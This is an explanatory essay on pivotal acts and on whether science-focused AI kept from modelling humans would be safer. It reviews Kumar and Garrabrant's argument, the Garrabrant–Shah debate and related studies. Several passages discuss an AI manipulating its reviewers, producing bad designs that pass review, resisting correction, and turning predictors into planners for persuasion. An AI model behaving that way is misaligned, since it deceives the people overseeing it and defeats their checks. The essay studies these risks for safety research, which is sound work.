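# Pivotal acts without human models, and the case of whole brain emulation

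## Pivotal acts, human models and the question that joins them

In AI safety, a pivotal act is a single action that decisively changes humanity's long-term prospects, usually by removing the danger from later unsafe AI. A human model is whatever in an AI system lets it predict people's thoughts, judgments, desires or behavior. Some researchers hope that an AI could make a pivotal act possible through science and engineering alone, and that it would be safer because it knew little about people. They use the term STEM AI for an AI that is highly capable in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and that its builders keep from learning about people.

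### What makes an act pivotal

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting powerful AI systems to do what their operators intend. His entry *Pivotal act* on Arbital, an online reference work, reserves the term for "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, an event that makes an equally lasting difference for the worse. At first "pivotal" covered both kinds of event, but researchers repeatedly found they had no precise word for the good ones, and by late 2021 they were using "pivotal" only for those.

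Nobody can measure effects a billion years out, so in practice the test is whether an act upsets the gameboard, meaning it either settles a win or drastically raises the chance of one. Arbital explains this with a deck of cards in which a few aces represent superintelligences, with red aces for good ones and black aces for ruinous ones. Cards are dealt until an ace comes up or some other card stops the game. An act that changes the aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, even though the game continues. An act that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome, but it isn't pivotal because it barely changes the odds, and slowing the deal by 1% falls even further short.

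Many valuable achievements fail this test. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal, because they would leave AI developers in the same situation as before. Arbital's candidates include enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive now. Another is an AI that stops all hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. A third is whole brain emulation, which means running a computer program that works as a particular person's brain does.

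Yudkowsky deliberately kept the definition narrow because he expected people to stretch it. For example, an AI might be so tightly sealed that it can only output proofs of theorems chosen beforehand, which a machine then checks and discards. Its defenders could say that it advances mathematics, that mathematics helps alignment research, and that the AI is therefore pivotal. Both premises are true enough, but the AI's contribution is only one of many, and it leaves the basic strategic situation unchanged. The same objection applies to STEM AI. Doing brilliant science doesn't make a system pivotal, so somebody has to name the discovery and say what changes once people have it.

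People have not kept very closely to the definition of a pivotal act. The post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* dates the spread of the term to MIRI's published conversations of 2021 and suggests that most people picked it up from context without reading the definition. One critic, replying to that post, would rather drop the term altogether, arguing that it puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroic schemes, which are usually not how people make complex systems safer.

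The complaint about the break between pivotal and non-pivotal acts has some merit. Arbital lists two cases as borderline: a world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120. It doesn't specify where, between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of eighty, an act becomes pivotal. This matters less for STEM AI, since the acts its proponents have in mind would far exceed any sensible threshold if they worked at all. The worry about heroic schemes is harder to dismiss, because a plan that depends on a single great act has little to fall back on if that act fails.

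### Why a limited AI needs a pivotal act

A limited AI is built to carry out a bounded task for its operators, not to pursue human values as a whole. This is attractive because nobody knows how to write down human values. An AI that controlled the future would need to have them right, but an AI designing a better microscope might need far less.

But even if a careful group builds a limited AI that works and harms nobody, other groups will still be building other AIs. Unless the limited AI does something that changes what happens when the next group succeeds, it helps the world very little. This is why Arbital treats the choice of pivotal act as the central question for limited AI: which act would change that outcome and only require an AI that is much safer to build because it can't do certain other things?

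Safety alone is easy to achieve. Arbital's examples of perfectly safe "AI" are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. But most interesting tasks seem to require general cognitive ability, and most interesting goals can involve arbitrarily complicated questions about what people value. A designer therefore has to find a task big enough to be pivotal and narrow enough that the AI can do it without the dangerous parts of general intelligence. Knowledge of people may be one of the parts to leave out.

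### Human models, and the safety plans that rely on them

A film-streaming service that predicts which film a subscriber will finish has a human model, even if it has no theory of the mind. It has learned enough patterns in what people click on and abandon to predict their next choice.

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, discussed a more ambitious kind of human model. Many alignment researchers cannot specify human values directly, so they propose that an AI learn them from what people say they prefer, what they do and what they approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant counted every model learned in this way as a human model, along with models that imitate other aspects of human thinking or behaviour. Their example is a highly accurate machine-learning model of whether people would answer yes or no to a description of some outcome. They distinguished such a model from people's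 actual preferences, meaning what people would want on reflection. A model of approval captures what looks good to someone with limited time and information, which can differ from what is good.

Two proposals come up throughout the debate. The first is iterated amplification, which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put forward in 2016 and 2017. It involves repeatedly training an AI to match a person helped by earlier versions of that AI. The person can answer harder questions with this help than alone, so each round gives the next AI a more capable target.

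HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an arrangement in which a person answers questions by consulting copies of themselves, who may do the same. Nobody has the computing power or technology to run it literally, and researchers use it mainly as the ideal that iterated amplification would approximate.

Both make human judgement central to the AI system. So does the other main family of plans, which grew out of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which the AI starts out unsure of its goal and learns it by interacting with a person who knows it. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*, a conversation published by Bensinger (2021), Garrabrant observes that most AI safety plans are close to one family or the other. If human models are themselves a source of danger, much of the field has been designing that danger into its systems.

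### How the question arose

When the 2019 essay came out, Ramana Kumar was a research scientist at DeepMind and a research associate of MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at MIRI. They asked for more work on approaches that do without human models, but did not ask anyone to abandon approaches that use them. They wanted engineering work, with concrete proposals and next steps that somebody could try. They wrote that almost all research of that kind took human modelling for granted, while the safety work that avoided it was mostly theory.

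They were cautious about human modelling partly because an AI that knows what people approve of can produce work that merely looks good to its inspectors. If it malfunctions, it also has the knowledge it would need to manipulate them. They acknowledged difficulties with avoiding human models too, including that they did not know how to get from a superb system for proving theorems, or for manufacturing things atom by atom, to a good future. They said that their arguments were not meant to be decisive, but they thought researchers should choose early whether to model humans, since it is something to do very well or not at all.

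Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who was at DeepMind by the time of the later conversation, replied underneath the essay, accepting much of its reasoning but rejecting its conclusion. He argued that an AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and that each bit of information its designers supply about what they want halves the number that remain, so ten bits leave about one possibility in a thousand. In his view, the most useful AI will be the one that takes in the most bits and interprets them correctly. But an AI with that much information about what people want already understands people well, so it has a human model whether or not anyone planned it. Keeping human models out therefore means giving the AI less information, which makes it less useful.

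Shah then asked who could accept a less useful AI in order to avoid human models. If developers compete freely, somebody will build the more useful one. He saw two ways to prevent this. The world might coordinate very strongly, or a single developer might get so far ahead that its AI could carry out a pivotal act before anyone else caught up, after which that developer could decide what not to build. Technical research on avoiding human models would matter mainly in the second case. But people and AI together would then have to change the course of the world while the AI could not consider how society would respond to its actions. Shah thought this left plans that people devise themselves, with the AI supplying a powerful but narrow capability, such as a new technology. He expected that to be very hard, though he admitted that he was relying on little more than intuition.

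The essay did not catch on as Garrabrant had hoped. When members of the forum LessWrong voted on the best posts of 2019, it finished well down the list. Garrabrant thought this was because readers naturally asked what to do instead and he had no viable alternative to offer them.

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the matter again in a live conversation on 28 February 2021, moderated by Eli Tyre of the Center for Applied Rationality. Rob Bensinger published the edited transcript that August. Garrabrant's main reason had changed by the time of the conversation, and he now cared most about oversight, meaning that people check what an AI does and how it arrives at it. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of hard work, researchers might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether an AI is modeling people for honest purposes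 or in order to manipulate them. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder as the work gets closer to manipulation.

Shah's view shifted too. He had initially thought that how much an AI learns about people depends on its task and little on how it is trained, so iterated amplification could produce an AI that was extremely good at physics but knew hardly anything about humans. Garrabrant pointed out that in iterated amplification the person has to check the AI's reasoning as well as do physics, and the AI learns about people from the checking. Shah said afterwards that he had not appreciated this before.

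### The three-part claim

What Garrabrant was defending, once the two of them had sorted it out, was a conjunction:

- an AI can do powerful science and engineering without human models;
- such an AI may be safer than one that has them;
- such an AI may be enough to save the world, which is to say enough for a pivotal act.

At the start of the conversation, as Bensinger records, he gave a "moderate probability" to the claim that systems without human models are significantly easier to align, and a "small but non-negligible probability" to the claim that anyone could save the world with them. He thought it improbable that all three claims were true, but probable enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was more pessimistic about each of the three, "but not by much".

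Small differences of that kind add up when claims have to hold together. Neither man gave figures, so the following ones are purely illustrative. Say there is a 0.4 chance that such an AI is possible, a 0.5 chance that it is safer if it is possible, and a 0.2 chance that it is enough if it is both possible and safer. Then

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or one chance in twenty-five, although no single part looked hopeless. Now shade each number down a little, to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.15. The product is 0.018, less than half of what it was.

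The "if" in each step also matters because making one part more plausible can make the others less so. Keeping out knowledge of people more strictly may strengthen the case for safety, but it also makes the AI harder to train and reduces what it can do. It is therefore a mistake to choose the most favourable reading of each part separately and multiply the results.

Whether a 4% chance would be worth pursuing depends on the other options, and Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about those much more than about the claims themselves. Garrabrant thought the other plans were in poor shape too and wanted as many different attempts as possible. Shah believed that an approach using human feedback and good oversight was more likely to work and could perhaps cut the risk in half. Taking the plans as wholes, he judged iterated amplification more than a hundred times as likely to work as the alternative,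 and he would not have put resources into the latter.

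## What counts as modelling humans

AIs can model humans to different degrees, which makes it harder to keep human models out of them. In the 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Shah said it is a mistake to treat this as a yes-or-no question, and he proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models humans. A single scale is probably still too simple, because an AI can know a great deal about people in one respect and nothing in another.

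### Kinds of knowledge about people

An AI that designs drugs has to predict what a dose does to a liver, and an AI that designs footbridges needs to know how much a crowd weighs. This knowledge of human bodies is almost no help in predicting what anyone believes or would approve of. The brain is an exception, because a sufficiently exact physical model of a person's brain would also predict that person's behaviour.

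It is difficult to give an AI people's preferences without also giving it some individual psychology, which covers what people notice, remember, believe and get wrong. To learn what people want from what they do, the AI needs at least a rough account of how they go wrong. Somebody who walks past a café may dislike it, may wrongly believe that it is closed, or may have meant to go in and then given way to a temptation further down the road. The program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) therefore infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from an agent's movements in a simple grid world. A few movements often fit several explanations, and human judges who saw the same movements also came up with a range of them.

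Knowledge of societies includes their conventions, which nobody could work out just from knowing that people are sensible. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, point out that a complex cooperative task may allow any number of workable conventions, of which people use only a few. In their clearest example, two AI agents that had to invent a language would almost certainly not arrive at English.

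The last kind is knowledge of agents in general, meaning whatever is true of anything that pursues goals based on beliefs. It is the hardest kind to classify as modelling humans or not. People are agents, but so are some computer programs, and an AI could learn about agency entirely from programs.

### How the knowledge gets in

Human models most obviously enter a system through its task. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses the example of a mass transit system for a new city, which a designer can hardly specify without describing its riders. Games show more exactly which tasks call for knowledge of people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares two tiny ones. In the competitive game, the AI plans for the worst case and makes the move that guarantees it 3 points. If its human opponent blunders, it gets 7, so its ignorance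 of human blunders does it no harm. In the cooperative game, the players share a payoff, and the AI makes the move that leads to 8 points if its partner also plays perfectly. If the partner blunders, both get 1, the worst possible result. This is why training by self-play can make an AI superb at Go but may leave it a poor teammate.

Carroll's team tested this in a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup. Agents that had trained only with other AI agents did very well with similar agents and much worse with a program that imitated human players. Agents that had trained with a human model did far better with that program. They usually did better with real people too, but by a smaller margin.

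That human model was very crude. The team built it from part of a set of about 16 recorded games for each kitchen, and it sometimes got stuck repeating a useless action until a hand-written rule made it do something random. It is still a human model, because it predicts what people will do next. But it can predict only how they move onions, dishes and soup around a kitchen, so it must be near the bottom of Shah's scale.

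Bakhtin and colleagues found the same pattern in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals, in a variant where the players cannot talk. An earlier program trained only by self-play was superhuman in a two-player version but did badly in the full game against agents that played like people. Their own agent plans its moves while staying close to a model of human play learned from records of human games. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of it had the highest average scores among players with more than two games. They argue that self-play alone would not be guaranteed to do well with people even with infinite computing power.

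A later result complicates this. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent only with itself, using no human data, but varied the *Overcooked* kitchens it played in. Their generator can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ layouts. With real people, these agents scored higher than agents trained with a varied population of partners, and participants rated them above agents trained by every other method in the study. So an AI can sometimes work well with people without any data about them. It is unclear how far this generalises. Much of the cooperation in a cramped kitchen may consist of keeping out of the way, which any partner would appreciate, and training in varied kitchens would not teach an agent to understand English.

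Physics and chemistry look easier than either kind of game. How a protein folds doesn't depend on what anyone expects, so predicting its shape requires no guess about a partner's habits.

Training data can teach an AI about people even when its task doesn't require that knowledge. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI that learns in a procedurally generated virtual world, where a program creates the surroundings, is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from text and video made by people. But a virtual world only helps if it contains no people. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) reports that agents learned the preferences of humans in their environment even though no one had set them that task. The researchers extracted what the agents had learned and used it to train a predictor of human preferences on less data. They had not yet tried this in more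 complex environments.

### Traces that people leave behind

Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, so an AI can learn about people from a task that isn't about them. Kumar and Garrabrant call the result an implicit human model. They gave no measurements, but language-processing researchers had some the same year.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three collections of questions and sentences that paid workers had written to train and test language software. A few workers had written most of the items in each collection. The researchers trained BERT, a language model of the time, to identify from an item alone whether one of the five most productive workers had written it, and if so which one. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a writer's items that the model finds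 with how often it is right when it names that writer. The scores for the top five writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 on a collection of commonsense questions, but below 0.5 on a much larger collection of sentence pairs with 380 writers.

The model also answered more accurately when the researchers labelled each question with its writer. Accuracy on a set of elementary science questions rose from 52.2% to 56.4%. The gains on the other two sets were under two points, and the one on the commonsense questions could have been chance. When the researchers tested the model on science questions by writers who were not in the training data, its accuracy was up to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. The model had evidently learned a good deal about how certain people write questions, even though the task was meant to be about science.

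This is evidence that the traces exist and that training picks them up. It is weaker evidence that training picks up anything like the writer's psychology, since a model can identify a writer by a favourite turn of phrase without representing what that writer wants. Paid workers who invent sentences also leave more traces of themselves than a physicist who writes down an equation.

The physical world also contains such traces. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019), which Kumar and Garrabrant cite on this point, starts with a robot that enters a room with an unbroken vase in the middle. Its operator, Alice, has told it to go to a purple door but forgot to mention the vase. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and if she didn't care about the vase, she would probably have broken it. The robot's program simulates the pasts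 that could have led to the present room, calculates which preferences would make Alice likely to leave the room in this state, and infers that she wants the vase intact. It doesn't infer much about the carpets, because they would look the same whether or not she cared about them.

The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions are unrealistic. The program is given an exact model of how the room works, and a person has chosen in advance which features it considers. It also fails when the vase stands somewhere Alice would never have walked, because the vase's survival is then no evidence of what she wants.

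The program is also built on the assumption that somebody like Alice exists, has goals and mostly acts on them, and this assumption matters more here. Without it, the program could not infer anything about her goals from an intact vase. A system with no concept of a person may therefore learn little from the information about people in a puzzle or a room, while a system that already has the concept can learn a lot from very little information.

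Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* shows how demanding a complete ban would be. It describes an AI that may model minds only by using an approved class of simple models. Its designers would need a reliable way to detect whenever the AI was modelling a human, or anything "partially affected by humans". Taken literally, that includes farmland, the carbon dioxide in the air and every laboratory instrument. A STEM AI could hardly work under such a rule, so its designers would have to decide how much leakage to tolerate.

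### The task and the feedback

Shah began the conversation believing that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task, even under iterated amplification. Garrabrant partly agreed. Suppose people have a skill for solving differential equations that they can't write down as code, but that isn't peculiarly human. An AI that learned only that skill from them would learn about equations rather than people. Garrabrant even thought that iterated amplification, at its best, should work almost as well on a physics problem if well-intentioned aliens took the place of the people. But he worried that having people check the AI's reasoning brought in "the richness of being human" even when the task avoided it.

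Shah restated the point in terms of two kinds of feedback. Results feedback is based only on what the AI produced. If the task is to design a magnet, a simulation can score each design, and the score will depend very little on who set up the test. Process feedback is based on how the AI reached its result. A physicist reads the reasoning and marks one step as promising, another as unclear and a third as a waste of time. What counts as unclear depends on what that physicist knows and finds easy to follow, and an AI trained on thousands of such marks will learn to predict them. Shah said this follows if there is no correct way of judging reasoning that is independent of humans, which both men found plausible but did not try to prove.

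Shah then estimated that process feedback would "10x" the amount of human information in a physics AI, while adding something like 1% for a sales or marketing AI. He said at the time that he had made up the 10, and the 1% is no better supported.

Shah's figures still help show what he and Garrabrant disagreed about. Suppose, for illustration, that with results feedback alone a physics AI absorbs 1 unit of information about people and a sales AI absorbs 1,000. On Shah's figures, process feedback takes the physics AI to 10 and the sales AI to 1,010. The task still makes far more difference than the feedback, as Shah claimed, and the physics AI ends up with about a hundredth of what the sales AI has. Yet nine tenths of the physics AI's information about people came from the feedback, which is Garrabrant's point. The task therefore matters more when choosing between a physics project and a sales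 project, but once someone has chosen physics, the feedback is the first place to look for the source of the AI's information about people.

Garrabrant also doubted that the amount of information was what mattered. Even in the sales case, where process feedback adds hardly any information, he felt it brought the AI somewhat closer to manipulation. He didn't explain why, but one reason might be that the marks given to a page of reasoning record what satisfies the person checking it, which would help a manipulator more than most facts about shoppers.

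Shah pointed out that researchers could run iterated amplification using feedback on results alone, but he and Garrabrant both expected its supporters to lose interest in that version. Giving up process feedback also has its own safety drawback. A strict procedure for the human overseers doesn't entirely solve the problem either. Donald Hobson, an audience member, objected that even people who are only solving equations will leak other information through what he called side channels. Garrabrant agreed in theory, but hoped that an AI could become very useful before the leaks mattered.

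### Measuring it in bits

To say how much an AI had absorbed about people, Garrabrant reached for mutual information, which is the number of bits that knowing one thing tells you about another. Take an engineer and an AI who each say yes or no to the question whether a proposed bridge will stand, and suppose that each says yes half the time. Before you hear from the AI, you are uncertain by one full bit about the engineer's answer. If the two agree 90% of the time, then hearing the AI's answer leaves you uncertain by

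−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

so the two answers share 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits.

The AI may have learned nothing about the engineer. An AI that works out every bridge correctly from physics will agree 90% of the time with any engineer who is right 90% of the time, and its answers will share 0.53 bits of information with that engineer's even if it has never encountered them. If the engineer is always right too, both answers in effect copy the same physical fact, and they share a full bit. But if you already know whether the bridge will stand, you know what each will say, so you learn nothing more about the engineer's answer from the AI's, and the shared information drops to 0 bits.

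Another AI might instead learn to copy the fallible engineer, mistakes included. If you know whether the bridge will stand, you are still 0.47 bits uncertain about what the engineer will say, and this AI's answer removes all of that uncertainty. The 0.47 bits of information about the engineer consist entirely of the pattern of errors. If the engineer never made any, this measure would be the same for the copying AI and the one that does physics.

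Hobson proposed such a correction, which was to condition the mutual information on physics and other background facts about the universe. Garrabrant had always wanted the test to use something he called "logical mutual information" rather than plain mutual information, but he said that nobody had invented the logical version yet.

Part of his difficulty was practical. Mutual information requires a probability distribution over the things being compared, and it isn't obvious what that distribution would be for one trained network and one human species. Even with a distribution, the calculation would be intractable. Conditioning on physics raises a deeper problem. In information theory, anything that follows from known facts counts as already known, however long the derivation would take. If human psychology followed from physics, then conditioning on enough physics would reduce the score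 of even an excellent human model to zero. Hobson thought the ordinary concept still worked, because a good deal of quantum randomness shaped human psychology, and he was content with computable approximations. Garrabrant thought the word "approximations" hid most of the problem.

To illustrate what he wanted, Garrabrant described a developer who wants a credit-scoring network that isn't racist. The developer checks whether applicants' race can be inferred from the network's last layer and, if so, trains the network until it can't. Garrabrant wanted a much better version of this method, applied to thinking about humans. Geva and colleagues ran a roughly similar check when they tried to identify the writer of a question, though they used the text rather than the inside of a network. Their check worked because they knew what to look for. A developer checking a STEM AI would have to decide what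 to look for, and counting bits wouldn't help, since a thousand bits about shoe sizes count the same as a thousand bits about what a tired inspector lets through.

### An AI that has never heard of humans

Another audience member asked whether reasoning about decision theory counts as modelling humans. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, and it makes no reference to humans. The questioner worried that an AI could be an expert in decision theory, know nothing about people, and still attack whoever was running the computer it ran on, by treating that person as an agent.

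*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a small system that learned about agents without any human data. Its network watches artificial agents move around grid worlds and learns to predict what they will do next. Some of the agents could see only part of their surroundings, and by watching them the network learned that an agent may act on a false belief. It passed a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists give to young children. In the test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look.

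The researchers distinguish a general theory of mind from an agent-specific one. The general part sits in the network's trained weights and covers what all the agents in training had in common. The specific part is what the network works out about one particular agent from watching it. In their simplest experiment, one to five observations sharpened its predictions considerably. An AI that has never heard of humans lacks the specific part, so it can't predict what people approve of or which conventions they follow. But it may have much of the general part, in which case it might learn about people quickly once it met some. People are much more complicated than agents in a grid world, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how long this would take.

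If a human model is whatever lets an AI predict people, then knowledge of agents in general counts as a weak one. An AI could use it to predict that a person who wants to get through a locked door will look for a key. Garrabrant called thinking about agents in general "already scary, but not as scary" as thinking about humans. Shah said that anyone who wants to exclude the reasoning an AI would need to turn against its operators should probably exclude general agency as well. Arbital also restricts modelling of agents other than humans, since its restricted AI must not model distant superintelligences or alien civilisations in any detail and has only a limited understanding of its own workings.

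To do what its supporters want, a ban on human models therefore has to be closer to a ban on models of minds. Arbital calls that "a very severe restriction". Garrabrant worried that it might not even be possible, because any system able to solve very hard problems may have to think about agents, if only to manage its own efforts. He said he was unsure which parts of agency would turn up in this way.

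## Whether an AI that knows little about people is safer

Keeping an AI from learning about minds would be a severe restriction, so its supporters need good reasons to expect it to make the AI safer. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives about half a dozen, some much stronger than others. Garrabrant later based his case mainly on another reason that isn't in the essay.

### The independent audit

Suppose developers have an AI that could design a new city's mass transit system. They think it is probably safe but aren't sure. They cut it off from the outside world and run it on data from an invented city, then on data from much odder ones. Each time it produces a sensible-looking plan, with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the developers should now give it the real city's data and build what it proposes.

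How much reviewers can trust an AI's transit plan depends on whether the AI models people. If it doesn't, a plan that looks good to them is decent evidence of a good plan, because the AI had little to draw on except its knowledge of transit. If it does, the plan may look good partly because of what the AI knows about the reviewers, and they have only their own judgement to tell the difference. People prefer not to be fooled, and an AI that had learned this preference perfectly would respect it. But then the developers are trusting that the AI has learned the preference, which is what they wanted to check.

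Some made-up numbers show how much a review can lose in this way. Say 30% of the AI's designs are good, and reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a design is good once it has passed:

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

Now say the AI has learned what reviewers like, and they pass 60% of its bad designs. The chance falls to

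0.27 / (0.27 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.27 / 0.69 ≈ 0.39.

Out of a hundred designs, reviewers pass 27 good ones in both cases, but the number of bad ones they pass rises from 7 to 42. Passing review then raises confidence that a design is good from 30% to only 39%, instead of 79%.

No one knows how far the pass rate for bad designs would rise. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that an AI will fool its developers to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. This condition is plausible for a transit plan whose faults only show up in its tenth winter, but less plausible for a mathematical proof that a computer can check line by line. They compare the problem to teaching to the test. If a student studies past tests instead of the material, the mark reflects skill at passing tests, and the higher it is, the less likely it is to reflect knowledge of the material.

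Leaving out human models wouldn't completely solve this problem. When reviewers reject a strange plan, the developers will probably alter the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may have tuned it to make mistakes that reviewers miss. The problem comes from altering the AI in response to what reviewers catch; discarding the failures and drawing again would leave the 0.79 unchanged. Kumar and Garrabrant call this tuning outer-loop optimisation. They consider it a weaker pressure than the one inside an AI that models its reviewers, which operates far more often than the developers make changes.

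In the discussion after LessWrong's vote on the best posts of 2019, Shah agreed that losing independent audits makes a catastrophe more likely, all else being equal, but he thought this mattered far less than getting the AI right. By the same calculation as before, if reviewers pass 60% of bad designs, a design that passes is good with probability 0.79 only if 72% of the AI's designs were good before review, instead of 30%. An AI that understood what passengers want might manage that, and it would then deserve as much trust as the ignorant AI while producing many more good designs. Nobody knows whether knowledge of people would improve the designs that much or would mainly make the AI better at persuading reviewers.

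Shah also pointed out that the audit checks whether a design suits people's preferences, so an AI that passes honestly must already have some information about those preferences. This weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because an AI can have a target for travel times that its operators wrote down and still not know what a tired reviewer overlooks.

Transit may also be an unusually easy case. One commenter observed that its quality has measures that can be stated briefly and without reference to people, such as reliability and travel time, and that human values in general have none. But where such measures exist, they also protect against an AI that does model people, because it can't improve a measured travel time by telling people what they want to hear. The independent audit therefore matters most for designs that involve people very little but whose quality nobody can measure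 before use. A new kind of reactor might be an example, if its worst faults take decades to appear.

Another commenter thought developers could get some independence without giving up human models. The AI would form many theories of which designs people approve of, all consistent with the examples it had seen, and choose a design that is acceptable on every theory. Or it could satisfy half of the theories and use the other half to test the design. The hope is that one theory will be close enough to people's actual preferences to rule out anything really bad. This is a sensible precaution, but all the theories come from the same reviewers' verdicts. If no reviewer has ever noticed a certain kind of fault, the examples will give the AI no reason to favour a theory that rules it out.

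Several safeguards give more protection when they fail independently. A third commenter imagined three, each with a 60% chance of working and each enough to prevent a disaster by itself. The chance that at least one works is about 94% (1 − 0.4³) if they fail independently, but only 60%, the same as for a single safeguard, if they always fail together. An AI with a good model of its operators would make the safeguards more likely to fail together, because the same people designed them all and probably had the same blind spots each time.

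### Bugs, threats and unexpected agents

Developers with a correct theory of safe AI could still make mistakes when they write the code. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want every design close to the intended one to be safe too, and they think these nearby designs are more dangerous when the AI knows a lot about human preferences. In their toy example, developers try to give the AI a bounded task but mistakenly make it pursue an objective without limit, and they also get a plus or minus sign wrong. If the objective was about solving puzzles, the result may be useless or even deadly, but the AI isn't trying to harm anyone. If the objective was about what people want, the AI works towards what they most want to avoid.

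OpenAI once had a small accident of this kind while training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings of its text. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also affected the penalty that kept the text close to normal language, so the output stayed fluent. OpenAI had told the raters to give sexually explicit passages very low marks, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else. The developers were asleep and only found out when training had finished.

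The accident makes the sign error seem more plausible. It also shows why a human model matters here, since the output was so bad only because the system had learned what people would rate as bad. But the developers found the mistake and lost only a training run, which fits Shah's objection. He did not believe that anybody would build a general-purpose optimiser, insert a mathematical description of its goal and then never be able to correct it, and he knew of no other scenario in which such a mistake would be very bad. So the argument is strongest for an AI that could prevent its own correction, and such an AI would pose other problems even without a sign error.

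Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about threats. If an AI accurately represents its operators' values and cares about satisfying them, an outsider can threaten to do something terrible to people unless the AI gives in. That threat wouldn't work on an AI that only cares about its puzzles. Shah thought this was an argument against alignment itself. Either the AI shares its operators' values and an outsider can threaten it, or it doesn't share them and the threats do its operators no harm, and he would much rather have an AI that shares them. A commenter suggested a case in between, in which an AI has the right values but makes decisions poorly and gives in when it shouldn't. Shah replied that people would want an AI to consult them before it made enormous concessions, so one that failed to ask would not be aligned.

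Another commenter objected that threats aren't really a risk from bugs, since anyone with goals can be threatened. The same person then asked about an AI that makes threats, which led to an exchange over which failures would be the worst. On one view, an AI that only wants paperclips will drive people extinct by taking everything they need, but an AI that almost wants human happiness will keep manipulating human brains, with results that might look like torture. This view supports Kumar and Garrabrant, who think the very worst outcomes depend on information about people. On the other view, the paperclip AI would have no scruples about threatening others with suffering, while an AI with values close to human ones might be compassionate enough to hold back. Neither side had evidence about how AIs with nearly correct values fail, and the question stayed open.

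Their last worry is that an AI that models people may come to contain something like a person. One danger is mind crime, the mistreatment of a mind that exists inside a computation. Another is an unexpected agent, a part of the AI that pursues goals of its own. To predict what a goal-directed person will do, an AI may search through a large space of possible predictors, some of which will themselves be goal-directed reasoners. The search might select one of these because it predicts well, even if it also has other goals. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that human models increased this risk only slightly. Shah agreed that any effect was small, but he wasn't convinced that human models must increase the risk at all.

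### Manipulation and the crime predictor

Shah accepted the argument about manipulation. An AI that wants to break into a secure system, hide what it is doing or talk its operators into something will find this much easier with a good psychological model of them, because it can predict their likely mistakes, the loopholes they will overlook and how they will react. Kumar and Garrabrant go further and claim that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", so that a small error could turn one into the other.

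One commenter thought the worry about AI that models people sounded like magical thinking. The commenter imagined a data scientist at a police department who notices that detectives waste time on cases they never solve. The data scientist wants to fit a simple statistical model to the department's records so that detectives can concentrate on the crimes they are likely to solve. The commenter asked whether anyone should forbid this project because the program is too close to one that tries to commit the perfect crime.

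A program that takes in facts about a burglary and outputs the probability that it will be solved has no goals and can't act. But it can take very little to turn a predictor into a planner. If somebody feeds the program thousands of imaginary burglaries and keeps the one least likely to be solved, the result is a crude plan for a burglary. Similarly, if somebody uses a predictor of human approval to search thousands of possible messages for the one most likely to get a yes, that is a crude form of persuasion. The predictor itself needn't change, so safety depends on whether it is being used in a search, and what the search is for.

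The police example is therefore a good objection to treating every human model as a hazard, but it is weaker when the model is part of a capable AI that already makes plans. The model's breadth also matters, because a model that predicts how a detective will answer almost any question might help someone deceive the detective, while a handful of variables about burglaries won't.

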